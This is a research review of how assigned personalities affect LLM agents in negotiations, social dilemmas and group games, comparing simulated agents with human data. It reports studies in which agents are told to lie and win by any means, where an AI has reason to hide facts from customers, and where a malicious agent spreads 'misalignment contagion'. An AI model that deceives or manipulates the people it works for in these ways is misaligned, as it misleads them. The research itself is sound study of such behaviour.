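Some of the published prompts show how this could mislead. An entry called "Loser" instructed the agent to be the worst negotiator possible. It scored 0 for both warmth and dominance, so its bad results would count as evidence against coldness. A very warm entry, "Therapist 2.0", instructed the agent to listen and show empathy, but also to make an extreme first offer, keep its limits secret and never walk away from a deal that was better than its alternative. That last instruction could raise the agreement rate without any warmth.

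The best all-round prompt also suggests that something other than personality matters. It told the agent to prepare by working out its goals, its price limits and what the other side probably wanted. The agent reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations, compared with about 68 per cent across the competition, and ranked near the top for both its own gains and the other side's ratings. The agent that claimed the most value had a prompt that used a technical trick to make other agents reveal their positions, and it ranked in the bottom 4 per cent for ratings.

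### Why warmth can pay when agreeableness costs

In most of the studies, including the competition's cases with several issues, softer agents got somewhat less from each deal they reached. The studies disagree about overall earnings, and much of that disagreement probably comes from how often negotiations failed.

About a third of the competition's negotiations ended without a deal, as did 36 per cent of the $100 games, so an agent could gain a lot by making more deals. In the seven-persona study, almost every negotiation succeeded whatever the persona, so a friendly manner could add few deals and results depended almost entirely on price. Keluskar and colleagues' agents with harsh personas almost never made a deal, so even excellent terms would have earned them very little.

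Warmth also differs from agreeableness. The competition's warm agents stood out for thanking the other side and using positive language, which a negotiator can do without lowering its price. Agreeable personas often include instructions to give way, such as "generous" or "yields under conflict". The competition scored warmth and dominance separately, so a prompt could be high in both, as "Therapist 2.0" was. A single agreeableness scale makes that combination hard to express, because its low end includes both coldness and toughness.

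This explanation needs a direct test. Vaccaro and Curhan propose assigning agents specific levels of warmth and dominance, such as 50 out of 100 for each, and varying one while keeping everything else the same. That would remove the problem of entrants choosing their own prompts. They caution that going from 60 to 70 may not change an agent's behaviour as much as going from 70 to 80. The assigned levels might also need checking against how agents play, since models in Abels and colleagues' games did poorly at following intermediate weights on a partner's payoff.

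*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023), an older study with trained agents, suggests that an agent can pursue its own interest and still close deals. The agents negotiated with people over books, hats and balls. The most successful one maximised its own score but had also learned to avoid outcomes where someone walked away. It also created value for its human partners, although nobody had trained it to do so.

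## Do models given a personality negotiate as people with that personality do?

Models given a personality do not reliably negotiate as people with that personality do. In the most direct comparison so far, agreeable models got worse results from a dispute than disagreeable ones, while agreeable people did about as well as anyone else. The human data are too limited to rule out a small effect in people, so the models may be exaggerating a weak human tendency.

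Whether models negotiate like people with the same personality matters to researchers who hope to use models in place of some human subjects. If an agreeable model concedes more than agreeable people do, researchers will draw the wrong conclusions about people from a simulated experiment. Someone who only wants an agent to haggle for them doesn't need to know how closely it matches people, only how well it performs.

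Whether models negotiate as people with the same personality do also matters for training. *Not My Truce* (Duddu, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) tested Trucey, a negotiation coach that runs on GPT-4o-mini. Of the 267 participants, 134 used it to prepare for a request such as a pay rise. They answered ten questions about their real supervisor's personality, and the coach then played a supervisor with a similar Big Five profile. Agreeable simulated supervisors collaborated more, and neurotic ones resisted more. Trainees could say how realistic the conversation felt, but one that feels realistic can still be misleading. If real agreeable supervisors are no more generous with pay rises than others, an employee who has practised with a generous simulated one may prepare too little.

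### The same dispute with people and models

The human data come from *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), in which 4,061 people from more than 75 countries role-played a dispute by text chat, mostly with one another. A buyer has paid $75 for a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey for a terminally ill nephew but received another player's. The seller is told that the website never promised a particular player and that all sales are final. Each has posted an insulting review of the other. They can negotiate over the refund, the reviews and who should apologise.

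Before the chat, each person divided 100 points among the issues by how much they cared about each. They could earn a bonus of up to $3, depending on how many of their own points they won. If either side walked away, both got $0.70. About 18 per cent of the disputes between two people ended with one side walking away.

*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* used the 248 of these disputes that had complete Big Five scores for both people. The researchers then had pairs of models act out the same dispute, 500 times with GPT-4o mini (which the paper calls GPT-4) and 250 times each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each agent's prompt described its personality with 15 adjectives, three per trait, graded like Huang and Hadfi's. The researchers drew the trait levels at random so that the agents as a group had about the same mix of personalities as the people, but no agent was modeled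 on a particular person.

For both people and models, the researchers estimated how each trait was related to the outcome, controlling for the partner's traits and for who was buyer or seller. The table's second column shows the change in a negotiator's score, out of 100, for each step up in their own agreeableness.

| Negotiators | Score per step of agreeableness | Who tended to accept the offer | Who tended to walk away |
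|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.69 (not significant) | The less neurotic player | No clear link |
| GPT-4o mini | −4.38 | No clear link | The more open player |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −2.50 | The less extraverted player | Nobody walked away |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −4.48 | No clear link | The more neurotic player |

None of the five traits predicted people's scores, but agreeableness lowered the score in all three models. Other traits mattered in some models. For example, extraverted GPT-4o mini agents scored higher, and Claude scored higher when its partner was agreeable.

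For GPT-4o mini, the paper also reports that each step up in agreeableness lowers the model's result by 2.62 points as buyer and 3.32 as seller. The seller figure is probably a misprint, because the same table puts the difference between the roles at 3.40 points, which would make the seller's loss about 6.0. A loss of 6.0 would also fit the overall loss of 4.38, which is close to the average of 2.6 and 6.0.

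Even with personality held constant, GPT-4o mini's disputes favored sellers, while human disputes favored buyers. The model's sellers scored about 34 points more than its buyers, whereas human sellers scored about 6 points less than human buyers.

### Accepting and walking away

Among people, each step up in neuroticism lowered a player's odds of being the one to accept the final offer by about 23 per cent. People were also more likely to accept when their partner was neurotic, which the paper suggests may be appeasement. But when one player accepts, the other made the offer, so these are the same finding and don't need separate explanations.

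No model reproduced this link with neuroticism. The analysis of buyers alone found one match between people and GPT-4o mini: more agreeable buyers were less likely to be the one who accepted. Both results only just reached statistical significance.

The human results also need some caution because the paper tested 90 relationships, between ten traits (five for each player) and nine measures of outcomes and tactics. Four or five significant results would be expected by chance, and there were seven in the human data. The evidence linking agreeableness to lower scores is much stronger, since the link appeared in all three models with a p-value below 0.001.

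The walk-away results also mirror each other exactly, so the analysis seems to cover only disputes that somebody left. If so, it shows which player left but not what makes talks break down. The paper suggests that GPT-4o mini and Gemini tend to leave when the two personalities are mismatched, but this doesn't follow from the mirrored figures.

How often talks broke down depended heavily on the model. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared the same 248 human disputes with simulated ones. People walked away from 13 per cent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from none, GPT-4.1 from 22 per cent and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 53 per cent. A researcher who used Gemini to study failed negotiations would see about four times as many as occurred between people.

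People walked away from only about 32 of the 248 disputes (13 per cent), so the lack of a clear link between personality and walking away is weak evidence that no link exists. The estimated effect of neuroticism was nearly three times as large in people as in Gemini, and in the opposite direction, but with so few cases it could easily be due to chance.

### Do models exaggerate, or did the human study miss an effect?

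One explanation for the gap in scores is that models turn a weak tendency into almost a rule. A person who ticks "agreeable" on a questionnaire can still get furious in a dispute over a jersey, but a model has the adjectives in its prompt for the whole conversation and may treat them as instructions. This would fit the results from the games, where agreeableness was far more strongly linked to cooperation in Gemini than in people.

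But there could still be an effect in people that the data didn't detect. The p-value for the human estimate implies a margin of error of about 3.3 points, so the true effect could be from −2.6 to +4.0 points per step. If a step means roughly the same for people and models, this range excludes the effects in GPT-4o mini and Gemini but just includes Claude's, so people could show the same effect as Claude.

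The estimated effect of personality in people could also be too small, because they described their own traits and errors in those descriptions would push the estimate towards zero. The researchers knew each model's assigned traits exactly. But the errors would have to shrink the estimate by more than about 40 per cent for the true effect in people to match that in GPT-4o mini or Gemini.

The two groups' scores also depended on priorities that were set differently. People chose their own, so someone who dislikes conflict could put most of their points on an issue they expected to win. The researchers gave the agents random priorities, except that more agreeable agents cared more about the apology, because agreeable people had also given it more weight. If apologies were harder to win than refunds or deleted reviews, agreeable agents would score lower even if they conceded no more than others.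 Rerunning the simulation with random weights for the apology would show how much this matters.

Some evidence from people matches the pattern in the models. Vaccaro and Curhan cite a 1998 study by Bruce Barry and Raymond Friedman, in which agreeableness and extraversion were a disadvantage when people bargained over a fixed amount but not when there was room for trades. The jersey dispute has several issues, which leaves room for trades, so agreeable people may have had no disadvantage in it. If so, the models reproduce a real human pattern in a setting where it doesn't apply.

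Models don't exaggerate every trait. More extraverted people made more threats, accusations and appeals to rules. The same link was a little over half as strong in GPT-4o mini and Gemini as in people, and it was absent in Claude.

### Hiring talks with simulated and real candidates

*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ran the same negotiations in simulation and with real users. In two scenarios, a job candidate negotiated salary and starting date with an AI hiring manager. In three others, the AI had a reason to hide something, such as the fact that a cheaper laptop would suit the customer.

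GPT-4o played both sides in 2,000 simulations, and 290 people took the user's side against the same AI agents. The researchers varied the AI in the same way in both versions, for example by changing its warmth or whether it showed some of its reasoning. They assigned the simulated users high or low extraversion and agreeableness, but measured the real users' personalities with a questionnaire.

In the hiring talks, extraverted candidates won more points whether they were simulated or real. Agreeableness lowered the simulated candidates' points but had only minor effects in people. The simulated candidates' personality affected the talks much more than the AI's design did. With real candidates, the design mattered more, especially whether the AI showed its reasoning.

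Outside the hiring talks, the results from simulated and real users clearly agreed in one more case. In one of the scenarios with something to hide, an AI that showed its reasoning helped both groups achieve their goals. In the laptop scenario, the two sets of results were almost opposite. When the AI showed its reasoning, a model rated the simulated conversations as less truthful and the conversations with real users as more truthful, although the real users themselves found the AI less truthful.

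The comparison is especially weak for agreeableness. Half of the simulated candidates were disagreeable by design, but only 9 of the 116 real candidates scored below the midpoint of the scale. The simulated candidates were also all at one extreme or the other, so their traits should matter more than those of real people, who mostly fall in between. The KODIS comparison avoids this problem by giving the models a human mix of traits. Cohen and colleagues also did not test individual effects for significance, so their results are better read as patterns than as firm findings.

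In a replication of 156 psychology experiments, models reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects, but the effects were two to three times as large as in people. This is only indirect evidence that models exaggerate the effects of personality, because most psychology experiments don't concern personality.

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2025) found an extreme effect in a smaller simulation of a similar hiring negotiation, which they used to try out *SOTOPIA-S4*, the software that Cohen and colleagues later used. Highly agreeable candidates reached a deal 95 per cent of the time, and disagreeable ones never did. It is hard to believe that disagreeable people never agree on the terms of a job they have already been offered.

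Disagreeable candidates averaged 4,180 of a possible 8,400 points even though they made no deals, and it isn't clear what those points were for. Agreeable candidates averaged about 5,230. In the later study's hiring simulation, which used the same payoffs, agreeableness lowered both the number of deals and the points. Zhou and colleagues note that their result is consistent with some research on people, but so is the opposite result. Since the simulations have produced both results, they are a poor guide to which is right.

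### The case for assigning personalities

A major advantage of simulation is that researchers can change a model's persona and leave the rest of the prompt alone. They can't randomly assign people an agreeable personality, so studies of people have difficulty separating the effects of agreeableness from those of age, experience and everything else that agreeable people have in common.

This is the basis of Vaccaro and Curhan's plan to vary agents' warmth and dominance separately, which they call "personality engineering". They argue that agents have four advantages over people: researchers can set their traits precisely, give them combinations of traits that are rare in people, rely on them to stay in character, and run thousands of them at once. For example, an agent could be both very warm and very dominant, a combination that negotiation theory often recommends but people find hard to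 keep up. Researchers could also have an agent switch from warm to dominant halfway through a negotiation to test whether the order matters.

For designing AI negotiators, this is a good plan, because it doesn't require the agents to resemble people.

The case for using these agents to learn about people is weaker. Random assignment shows how a persona affects the model, and in the jersey dispute that effect differed from the one seen in people and varied between models. Some of the agents' advantages are also differences from human behaviour. Vaccaro and Curhan value agents that stay warm when the other side is hostile, because this isolates the effect of the persona. But in Hale and colleagues' data, much of a dispute seems to consist of people reacting to hostility. When sellers answered anger with anger, buyers got angrier still, and these were typically the disputes that ended with someone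 walking away. A simulation whose agents don't react to hostility would miss this escalation.

Vaccaro and Curhan accept that an agent's warmth may not correspond to a stable human disposition and that results may vary between models. They propose combining large simulations with smaller human samples and using the human data to correct the simulations. This is sensible, and under the right assumptions it needs fewer people than a study without models. But the correction can only be as good as the human data, and 248 disputes were not enough to tell whether agreeableness lowers people's scores by 2 points or raises them by 2. Measuring an effect of that size reliably from human data alone would take roughly five times as many disputes. Collecting that many is feasible, since the full KODIS collection already contains well over a thousand disputes between two people, but most of them lack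 the personality scores.

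## What happens when agents with different personas share a group?

A few agents with an unusual persona can change how a whole group plays. Whether they do depends largely on how central they are, whether the others can see what they do, and whether the others can punish or avoid them. Most of the evidence comes from small or older models, often with only a few runs per condition.

### Why researchers mix personas

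Agents that run on the same model with the same prompt tend to act alike, so they are a poor substitute for a varied group of people. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) put 625 agents on a network where each had four neighbours. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma that people had already played on the same network. Of nine open models, Llama 4 came closest to people's average cooperation rate, cooperating in 29 per cent of rounds compared with 37 per cent for people. But individual cooperation rates varied less among the agents, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points compared with 17 among the people.

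On a second network, where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours, the agents varied almost as much as the people (15 versus 16 points). This may be because the agents there faced more varied situations, even though their prompts were just as similar.

In *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026), 540 agents in groups of four drew materials from a shared store, and then each stated how much it would take at ten levels of withdrawal by the others. When the payoffs had no lasting consequences, 92 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, 95 per cent of Nova Pro agents and all the Llama 4 Maverick agents planned to take less when others took more. No agent in any condition planned to always take the maximum. About 30 per cent of people are free riders in a similar test, but the comparison is weak because that test used a public goods game and because the store in this study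 always supplied whatever an agent asked for, so agents had nothing to gain at one another's expense.

Neither study assigned values or traits. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues told some agents that they were high-school students, or gave them a gender, and got similar results. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gave models the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of 50 real participants. The models still did worse than people when the game rewarded different answers, and the personas made them worse at matching one another when it rewarded the same answer. Demographic details alone therefore seem to add little useful variety.

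A group can also mix different models. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), some models were self-interested and others altruistic, whichever version of the prompt they received.

In the prisoner's dilemma, personas can easily produce a population with many defectors. Downes and colleagues, however, predict that varied personas will not produce free riders, reasoning that a model has no interests of its own to protect.

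### Sixteen personality types

*NetworkGames* gave its agents personas from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people by four either-or preferences: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. These combine into 16 types, each with a four-letter code such as ENTJ. Many psychologists distrust the test because most people score near the middle of its scales and many get a different type when they retake it. Xuan Qiu chose it for the paper because either-or traits are easy to switch in a prompt. This is a reasonable way to create varied agents, but the results are not evidence of how people with those types would play.

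The agents ran on Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. Each prompt listed five traits of the agent's own type and named the opponent's type. Every type played itself and every other type, with ten 20-round games per pairing.

The average cooperation rate was 49 per cent, but rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 31 points. Feeling types cooperated in 76 per cent of rounds and thinking types in 22 per cent. Introverts cooperated slightly more than extraverts (52 and 46 per cent), and the other two preferences made no clear difference.

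When Qiu removed both players' types from the prompt, cooperation fell to 7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The personas therefore created nearly all the variation in cooperation and raised the average. In Hishiki and colleagues' simulation with Gemini, by contrast, assigned traits lowered the average. Mixed personas may raise cooperation in a group whose model defects by default and lower it in one whose model already cooperates.

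The wording of the prompts probably contributed to the divide. Three of the 16 descriptions, all for feeling types, mention valuing "harmony and cooperation", and the moves in the game were called COOPERATE and DEFECT. But the same divide appeared, slightly more sharply, when the prompt gave only the name of the type, so the model seems to have its own stereotypes of how each type behaves.

### Do the exploiters profit?

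Thinking types often defected while the feeling types they played against kept cooperating. Over 20 rounds, thinking types averaged 45.5 points and feeling types 41.2. Each would have earned 60 if both had always cooperated.

Feeling types were easy to exploit partly because the agents hardly seemed to react to what their opponents had done. Removing the record of earlier rounds left the average cooperation rate at 49 per cent. Agents can't punish defections they have no record of, so the rate would probably have changed if they had been retaliating much.

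Exploitation earned more points in some models but not in others. In Gemma 3 4B, feeling types cooperated in 58 per cent of rounds and thinking types in only 2 per cent, yet feeling types earned more (35.5 points compared with 31.5). Some groups of feeling types cooperated with one another almost constantly, and Qiu suggests that they also retaliated against thinking types. In a small Qwen model, thinking types earned more, as they had in Llama.

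Which personas do better also depends on the game's payoffs. In a stag hunt, where cooperating with a cooperator yields more than defecting, Llama agents with feeling personas earned more than those with thinking personas.

### Network shape and hubs

Qiu next placed 50 agents of mixed types in networks of different shapes. Each agent played all its neighbours, and its prompt included the share of them that had cooperated in the previous round. In the "regular" network, every agent had four neighbours. For the two "small-world" networks, Qiu linked nearby agents, then redirected 10 or 50 per cent of the links at random to create shortcuts. In the "scale-free" network, a few agents, called hubs, had many more links than the rest.

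The table shows the share of links on which both agents cooperated, in three runs with different random starting points. The last column shows clustering, or how often an agent's neighbours are also linked to each other.

| Network | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 47.8% | 64.6% | 52.1% | 0.090 |
| Small-world, 10% redirected | 45.6% | 62.7% | 51.0% | 0.343 |
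| Small-world, 50% redirected | 36.7% | 58.1% | 47.8% | 0.138 |
| Scale-free | 42.0% | 54.5% | 45.5% | 0.261 |

The regular network did best in every run, and more shortcuts meant less cooperation. Qiu argues that tight clusters protect cooperators, while shortcuts let exploiters reach them from a distance. But the regular network had the lowest clustering of the four, so clustering can't explain why it did best. Every agent in it had the same number of neighbours, which may have helped.

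The network's shape also had a fairly small effect. The regular network scored 4 to 11 points higher than the one with the most shortcuts, but its results differed by 17 points between runs. In the study by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, changing the network altered average cooperation by less than 4 points among both people and Llama 4 agents.

The hubs' personas mattered more. Qiu gave the five best-connected agents in the scale-free network, the hubs, the same type and left the other agents mixed. Both agents cooperated on 67.5 per cent of links when the hubs were ESFJ, a feeling type, 28.0 per cent when they were ENTJ, a thinking type, and 43.8 per cent when they were mixed too. The gap between ESFJ and ENTJ hubs was at least 27 percentage points in all three runs, and it was still 23 points in a network of 300 agents with 30 hubs.

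Some of this gap comes from the hubs' own play, because hubs take part in many of the links and a link can't count as mutual cooperation if the hub defects. Reporting the links between ordinary agents separately would show how much the hubs changed other agents' behaviour.

### A colony on Mars

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* mixed agents with different social value orientations (SVO) in Port of Mars, a game for five settlers. In each of nine rounds, the settlers divide their time between maintaining the colony and collecting resources that earn them points. They can also play "dirty" cards, which earn points but damage the colony. If the colony collapses, everyone's points fall to zero.

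All five settlers ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, with SVO angles of −15, 0, 15, 30 and 60 degrees. The competitive settler, at −15 degrees, spent about 3 blocks of time per round on the colony and averaged 10 points. The altruistic settler, at 60 degrees, spent about 7 blocks and averaged 4 points. The competitive settler also played 60 per cent of the dirty cards it could have played, while the altruistic one played 20 per cent.

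The colony survived in 81 per cent of games, more often than in recent experiments with people. The paper suggests that the model may have prosocial habits that an SVO instruction can't fully override. The competitive settler's continued contributions fit that explanation, but a purely selfish player who feared losing all its points would also contribute. Stronger wording also had more effect in another test, where settlers described with words such as "selfish" and "Machiavellian" spent only about a fifth as much on the colony as settlers described as altruistic and generous.

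The paper's other explanation is that the agents held a planning meeting every round. The meetings helped, since fewer colonies survived without them, but 71 per cent still did.

Colonies tended to collapse when their generous members, the settlers with high angles, contributed less. Groups with angles as low as −30 degrees spent less on the colony overall, and their members often earned fewer points, probably because more of their colonies collapsed.

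### Choosing a leader

In Port of Mars, colonies survived less often when the leader had a high SVO angle. Selfish leaders may have done better because they urged others to contribute, even when they planned to contribute little themselves. A generous settler already gave nearly all it could, so making it the leader added little. When everyone knew who the leader was, about 83 per cent of colonies survived, roughly the same as with no leader. When only the leader or only the other settlers knew, about 67 per cent survived.

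Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, found nearly the opposite in a simulated fishing community where leaders had more influence over the group. In each cycle, the leader proposed a plan for the catch, all agents privately decided how much to take, and the leader reported on the results. The remaining stock then grew by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to a fixed maximum. A run lasted six cycles unless the stock fell too low, which ended it early.

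Only leaders and candidates had SVO personas. In some groups one leader stayed in office throughout, and in others four voters chose among four candidates every cycle. The table gives the results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful.

| Leader | Total catch | Average cycles survived | Runs that lasted six cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0% |
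| Fixed, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 | 40% |
| Fixed, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 | 80% |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 90% |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 63% |

Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders caught 55 per cent more than groups without a leader and survived more than twice as long. Groups without a leader also had no shared plan or report on the catch, so the improvement may not come from the leaders' personas. But a plan alone wasn't enough, since groups with a fixed competitive leader did worse than those with no leader.

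Elected leaders also beat fixed leaders on average, by 17 per cent in total catch. However, the fixed-leader average includes the disastrous competitive leaders, and GPT-4o groups with a fixed prosocial leader did better than those that held elections. Voting probably helped mainly by keeping bad leaders out, since prosocial and altruistic candidates won most of the votes and competitive ones often got none.

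The results for selfish leaders may differ between the two games because the leaders had different powers. A competitive leader in Port of Mars could still ask everyone else to maintain the colony, whereas one in the fishing community set a plan for the whole group's catch. The studies also used different models, which may explain part of the difference.

### Two players who always give

In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a generous minority without any special role can raise everyone else's contributions. Ten players played a public goods game for ten rounds. Zero, one or two of them were "anchors", scripted to contribute everything they had. The others ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 and had no assigned persona. Each token in the pot returned 0.3 tokens to every player.

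Without anchors, the estimated contribution started at around 55 per cent of a player's wealth and fell by about 3 percentage points per round. One anchor nearly stopped the decline, and two turned it into a rise of about 1 point per round. These figures exclude the anchors' own contributions, so the other players themselves gave more.

Hu and colleagues then tested whether the change would last. Each agent played one more round with nine strangers, keeping only a summary of its beliefs. Having played with anchors made no significant overall difference to how much agents gave. Gemini remained generous, DeepSeek gave about 4 of its 10 tokens, and GPT-4.1 gave very little. Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied with the norm without adopting it.

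The exception was GPT-4.1, which gave about 2 tokens more after playing with two anchors when everyone could see each player's contributions. That result comes from only six groups. The test is also demanding, because a person who had come to value cooperation might still be careful with strangers in a single round.

Hu and colleagues also argue that anchors encouraged free riding. With two anchors, agents underestimated the other players' average contribution by about 5 points, then gave about 4 points less than their estimate. But two anchors would produce roughly this 9-point gap even if they made nobody more selfish. If the eight ordinary players each give 60 per cent, each of them faces seven players who give 60 per cent and two who give 100 per cent. The others' average is then 69 per cent, which is 9 points more than each ordinary player gives.

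### One disagreeable teammate

In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar and colleagues hoped that a single critic might stop a team from agreeing too quickly. In a small pilot, they gave one agent the harsh low-agreeableness persona, placed it first, second or third in the team, and left the other agents at baseline. The table shows the average number of milestones reached.

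| Team | Baseline | Critic first | Critic second | Critic third | All disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, research | 10.47 | 9.70 | 4.20 | 7.60 | 3.53 |
| Grok-3, research | 17.00 | 13.60 | 12.90 | 13.10 | 11.83 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, research | 9.75 | 6.10 | 7.67 | 4.00 | 5.82 |
| GPT-4o, coding | 11.05 | 10.90 | 10.70 | 9.30 | 9.50 |
| Grok-3, coding | 14.15 | 12.30 | 7.10 | 7.60 | 10.90 |
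| DeepSeek V3.1, coding | 12.06 | 9.20 | 5.33 | 10.10 | 8.80 |

In research teams of GPT-4o agents, one disagreeable agent did almost as much damage as a whole disagreeable team when it spoke second, but very little when it spoke first. Perhaps the second speaker can reject the opening idea before anyone builds on it, while the first has no proposal to attack yet.

Keluskar and colleagues recommend using a disagreeable agent only as a critic in the lead position. That position was the least harmful for GPT-4o and Grok-3, but not for DeepSeek. No position in the table beat the baseline, so the pilot gives no evidence that adding a critic improves a team.

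In five of the 18 cases, a team with one disagreeable member did worse than a team in which everyone was disagreeable. This could be due to chance, since the pilot was small. But research on human teams also links large differences in agreeableness to worse performance, so a mismatch between members may cause some of the harm.

### Visibility, punishment and leaving

Agents can respond to a minority only if they can see what it does or its effect on the group. When Qiu removed the information about neighbours' moves from the prompts in *NetworkGames*, the share of links with mutual cooperation fell from 37–48 per cent to 23–25 per cent, and the differences between networks disappeared. In the public goods game, Hu and colleagues showed players either each player's contribution or only the group average. Showing individual contributions slowed the decline in giving about as much as adding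 one anchor did.

Knowing who is free riding is less useful if nobody can punish that player alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can defect against one partner and keep cooperating with the rest, but in the public goods game, a player who withholds tokens to punish a free rider hurts everyone, including the anchors.

Voting can remove a selfish leader from office, but the leader stays in the group. In Faulkner and colleagues' GPT-4o groups with one candidate of each SVO type, the competitive candidate took about 11.5 units of fish per cycle, while the sustainable amount with a full stock and average growth was 6.25 per agent. Half of these groups lasted six cycles, compared with 90 per cent of the groups that leaned altruistic and had no competitive candidate. Among groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents, at least 90 per cent of those with a competitive candidate lasted all six cycles. One greedy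 member may matter less in a larger group, but the different model could also explain the result.

Being able to leave could protect cooperative agents. The links in *NetworkGames* were fixed, so a feeling type could not drop a neighbour who kept exploiting it, but agents in Hishiki and colleagues' simulation could move away from defectors. Nobody has yet run the same mixed group with and without the option to leave.

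## Do personas last, spread or die out as agents keep playing?

Personas can last, spread or die out, depending on the model and on who copies whom. After a few rounds of play, some models describe themselves as less kind, especially if another player is malicious. When players copy whichever persona scores best, cooperative personas usually do well in two-player games, but selfish ones take over in large anonymous groups.

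These results involve three kinds of change. A persona can drift within a conversation as the model's replies and the events of the game accumulate after the original instruction. Other agents can influence it through what they say and do. Personas can also spread by selection, when successful ones multiply and the rest disappear. Selection can change a population even if every agent has a fixed persona, as the agents in Qiu's networks do.

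### Trait scores before and after a game

Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, looked for drift and influence in three-player versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and Chicken (where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both sides). In each of five rounds, the players exchanged short messages and then chose whether to cooperate with each opponent.

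The researchers followed only the player with the default persona, "a competitive game player". In uniform games, all three players had this persona. In mixed games, that player faced one benevolent and one malicious opponent. The malicious player was told to win "by any means necessary" and to lie if that helped.

Before and after each game, the default player answered yes-or-no questions about 12 traits. A trait's score is the share of answers that fit it, from 0 to 1. The table shows how two of the scores changed.

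| Model | Agreeableness, uniform | Agreeableness, mixed | Machiavellianism, uniform | Machiavellianism, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.17 | −0.32 | +0.06 (not significant) | +0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.09 | −0.15 | +0.14 | +0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.04 | +0.03 | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| gpt-oss-120b | No change | No change | No change | +0.01 (not significant) |

In Llama-3.3-70B, scores on five of the six prosocial traits fell significantly in uniform games, which had no malicious player, and all six fell in mixed games, which had one. Something about playing the game must have caused the falls in uniform games. The larger changes in mixed games are evidence that the malicious player influenced the others, which Chang and colleagues call "misalignment contagion". This effect is clear only in Llama and DeepSeek. Qwen's scores changed about as much without a malicious player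 as with one, and several of gpt-oss-120b's prosocial scores rose in both settings.

Chang and colleagues suggest that models drift partly because they give less weight to the system prompt as a conversation grows. But these conversations were short, averaging under 1,900 tokens for every model. If the explanation were right, repeating the system prompt before each reply should also have reduced drift, but it increased it. In mixed games, Llama's agreeableness fell by 0.46 with the repetition and 0.32 without it.

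A simpler explanation is that the repeated prompt describes a competitive player. The default player may have been moving closer to its persona during the game, and away from the kindness it learned in training. About a quarter of the games without repetition also used a version of the prisoner's dilemma that threatened the lowest scorer with shutdown, which could make any player less trusting.

### Reminding a model of its kinder traits

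Chang and colleagues propose a remedy that also works through the prompt. Before the game, they find the traits on which the model scores above 0.85, nearly all of them prosocial. During the game, a script repeats the system prompt and adds a statement that fits one of those traits, such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect."

With this reminder before every reply, Llama's agreeableness fell by only 0.06 in mixed games, and DeepSeek's did not fall at all. By the researchers' criteria, the reminder beat plain repetition in 33 of 40 comparisons. Repetition was easy to beat because it often did harm, but in Llama and DeepSeek the reminder also did better than no intervention. Some changes remained, such as a 0.20 rise in Llama's agreement that the ends justify the means, compared with 0.31 with no intervention.

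The reminder has to be frequent to work. When the script added it before only about a quarter of replies, Llama's agreeableness fell by 0.35, slightly more than it did with no intervention.

Chang and colleagues report trait scores but not how often the default player cooperated. The reminders come from the same collection of statements as the test questions, so a model that has just read that it believes in kindness may agree with similar statements without playing any differently. Self-reports are also often a poor guide to behaviour. The closest thing to a behavioural result is the win rate. The default player won more often with the remedy than with repetition in three of the four models, but Llama's malicious player still won over 86 per cent of games with either method.

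### A personality as a gene

*An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior* (Suzuki and Arita, 2023) studied selection by treating a short written description of a personality as a gene. The figures below come from the expanded version (Suzuki and Arita, 2024). Both versions used Llama 2 13B, a small model from 2023.

Each of 30 agents starts with one of seven personalities, ranging from selfish to cooperative. One is "Open to team efforts, but self-interest frequently overrides collective goals." The model's prompt contains the personality, the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and the moves of the last two rounds, and the model outputs a move. Two players can play two rounds in 16 ways, so the program prompts the model for a move in each case and stores the 16 moves as that personality's strategy.

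Every agent then plays every other agent for 20 rounds, and each move has a 5 per cent chance of being switched to its opposite. The next generation consists of copies of the current agents, with each agent's chance of being copied proportional to its average payoff. In 5 per cent of cases, the model rewrites the copied personality to sound slightly more cooperative or slightly more selfish, at random. Each rewritten personality gets its own 16 answers, and the cycle repeats for 1,000 generations.

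In the run that Suzuki and Arita describe most fully, selfish personalities took over first, and the cooperation rate stayed near 5 per cent until about generation 300. It then rose unevenly to about 75 per cent around generation 850. By then the population included agents with the personality "Thrives in teamwork, prioritizing shared growth and success." A personality that "prioritizes personal success and growth at all costs" then spread, and the rate fell to 15 per cent within about 50 generations.

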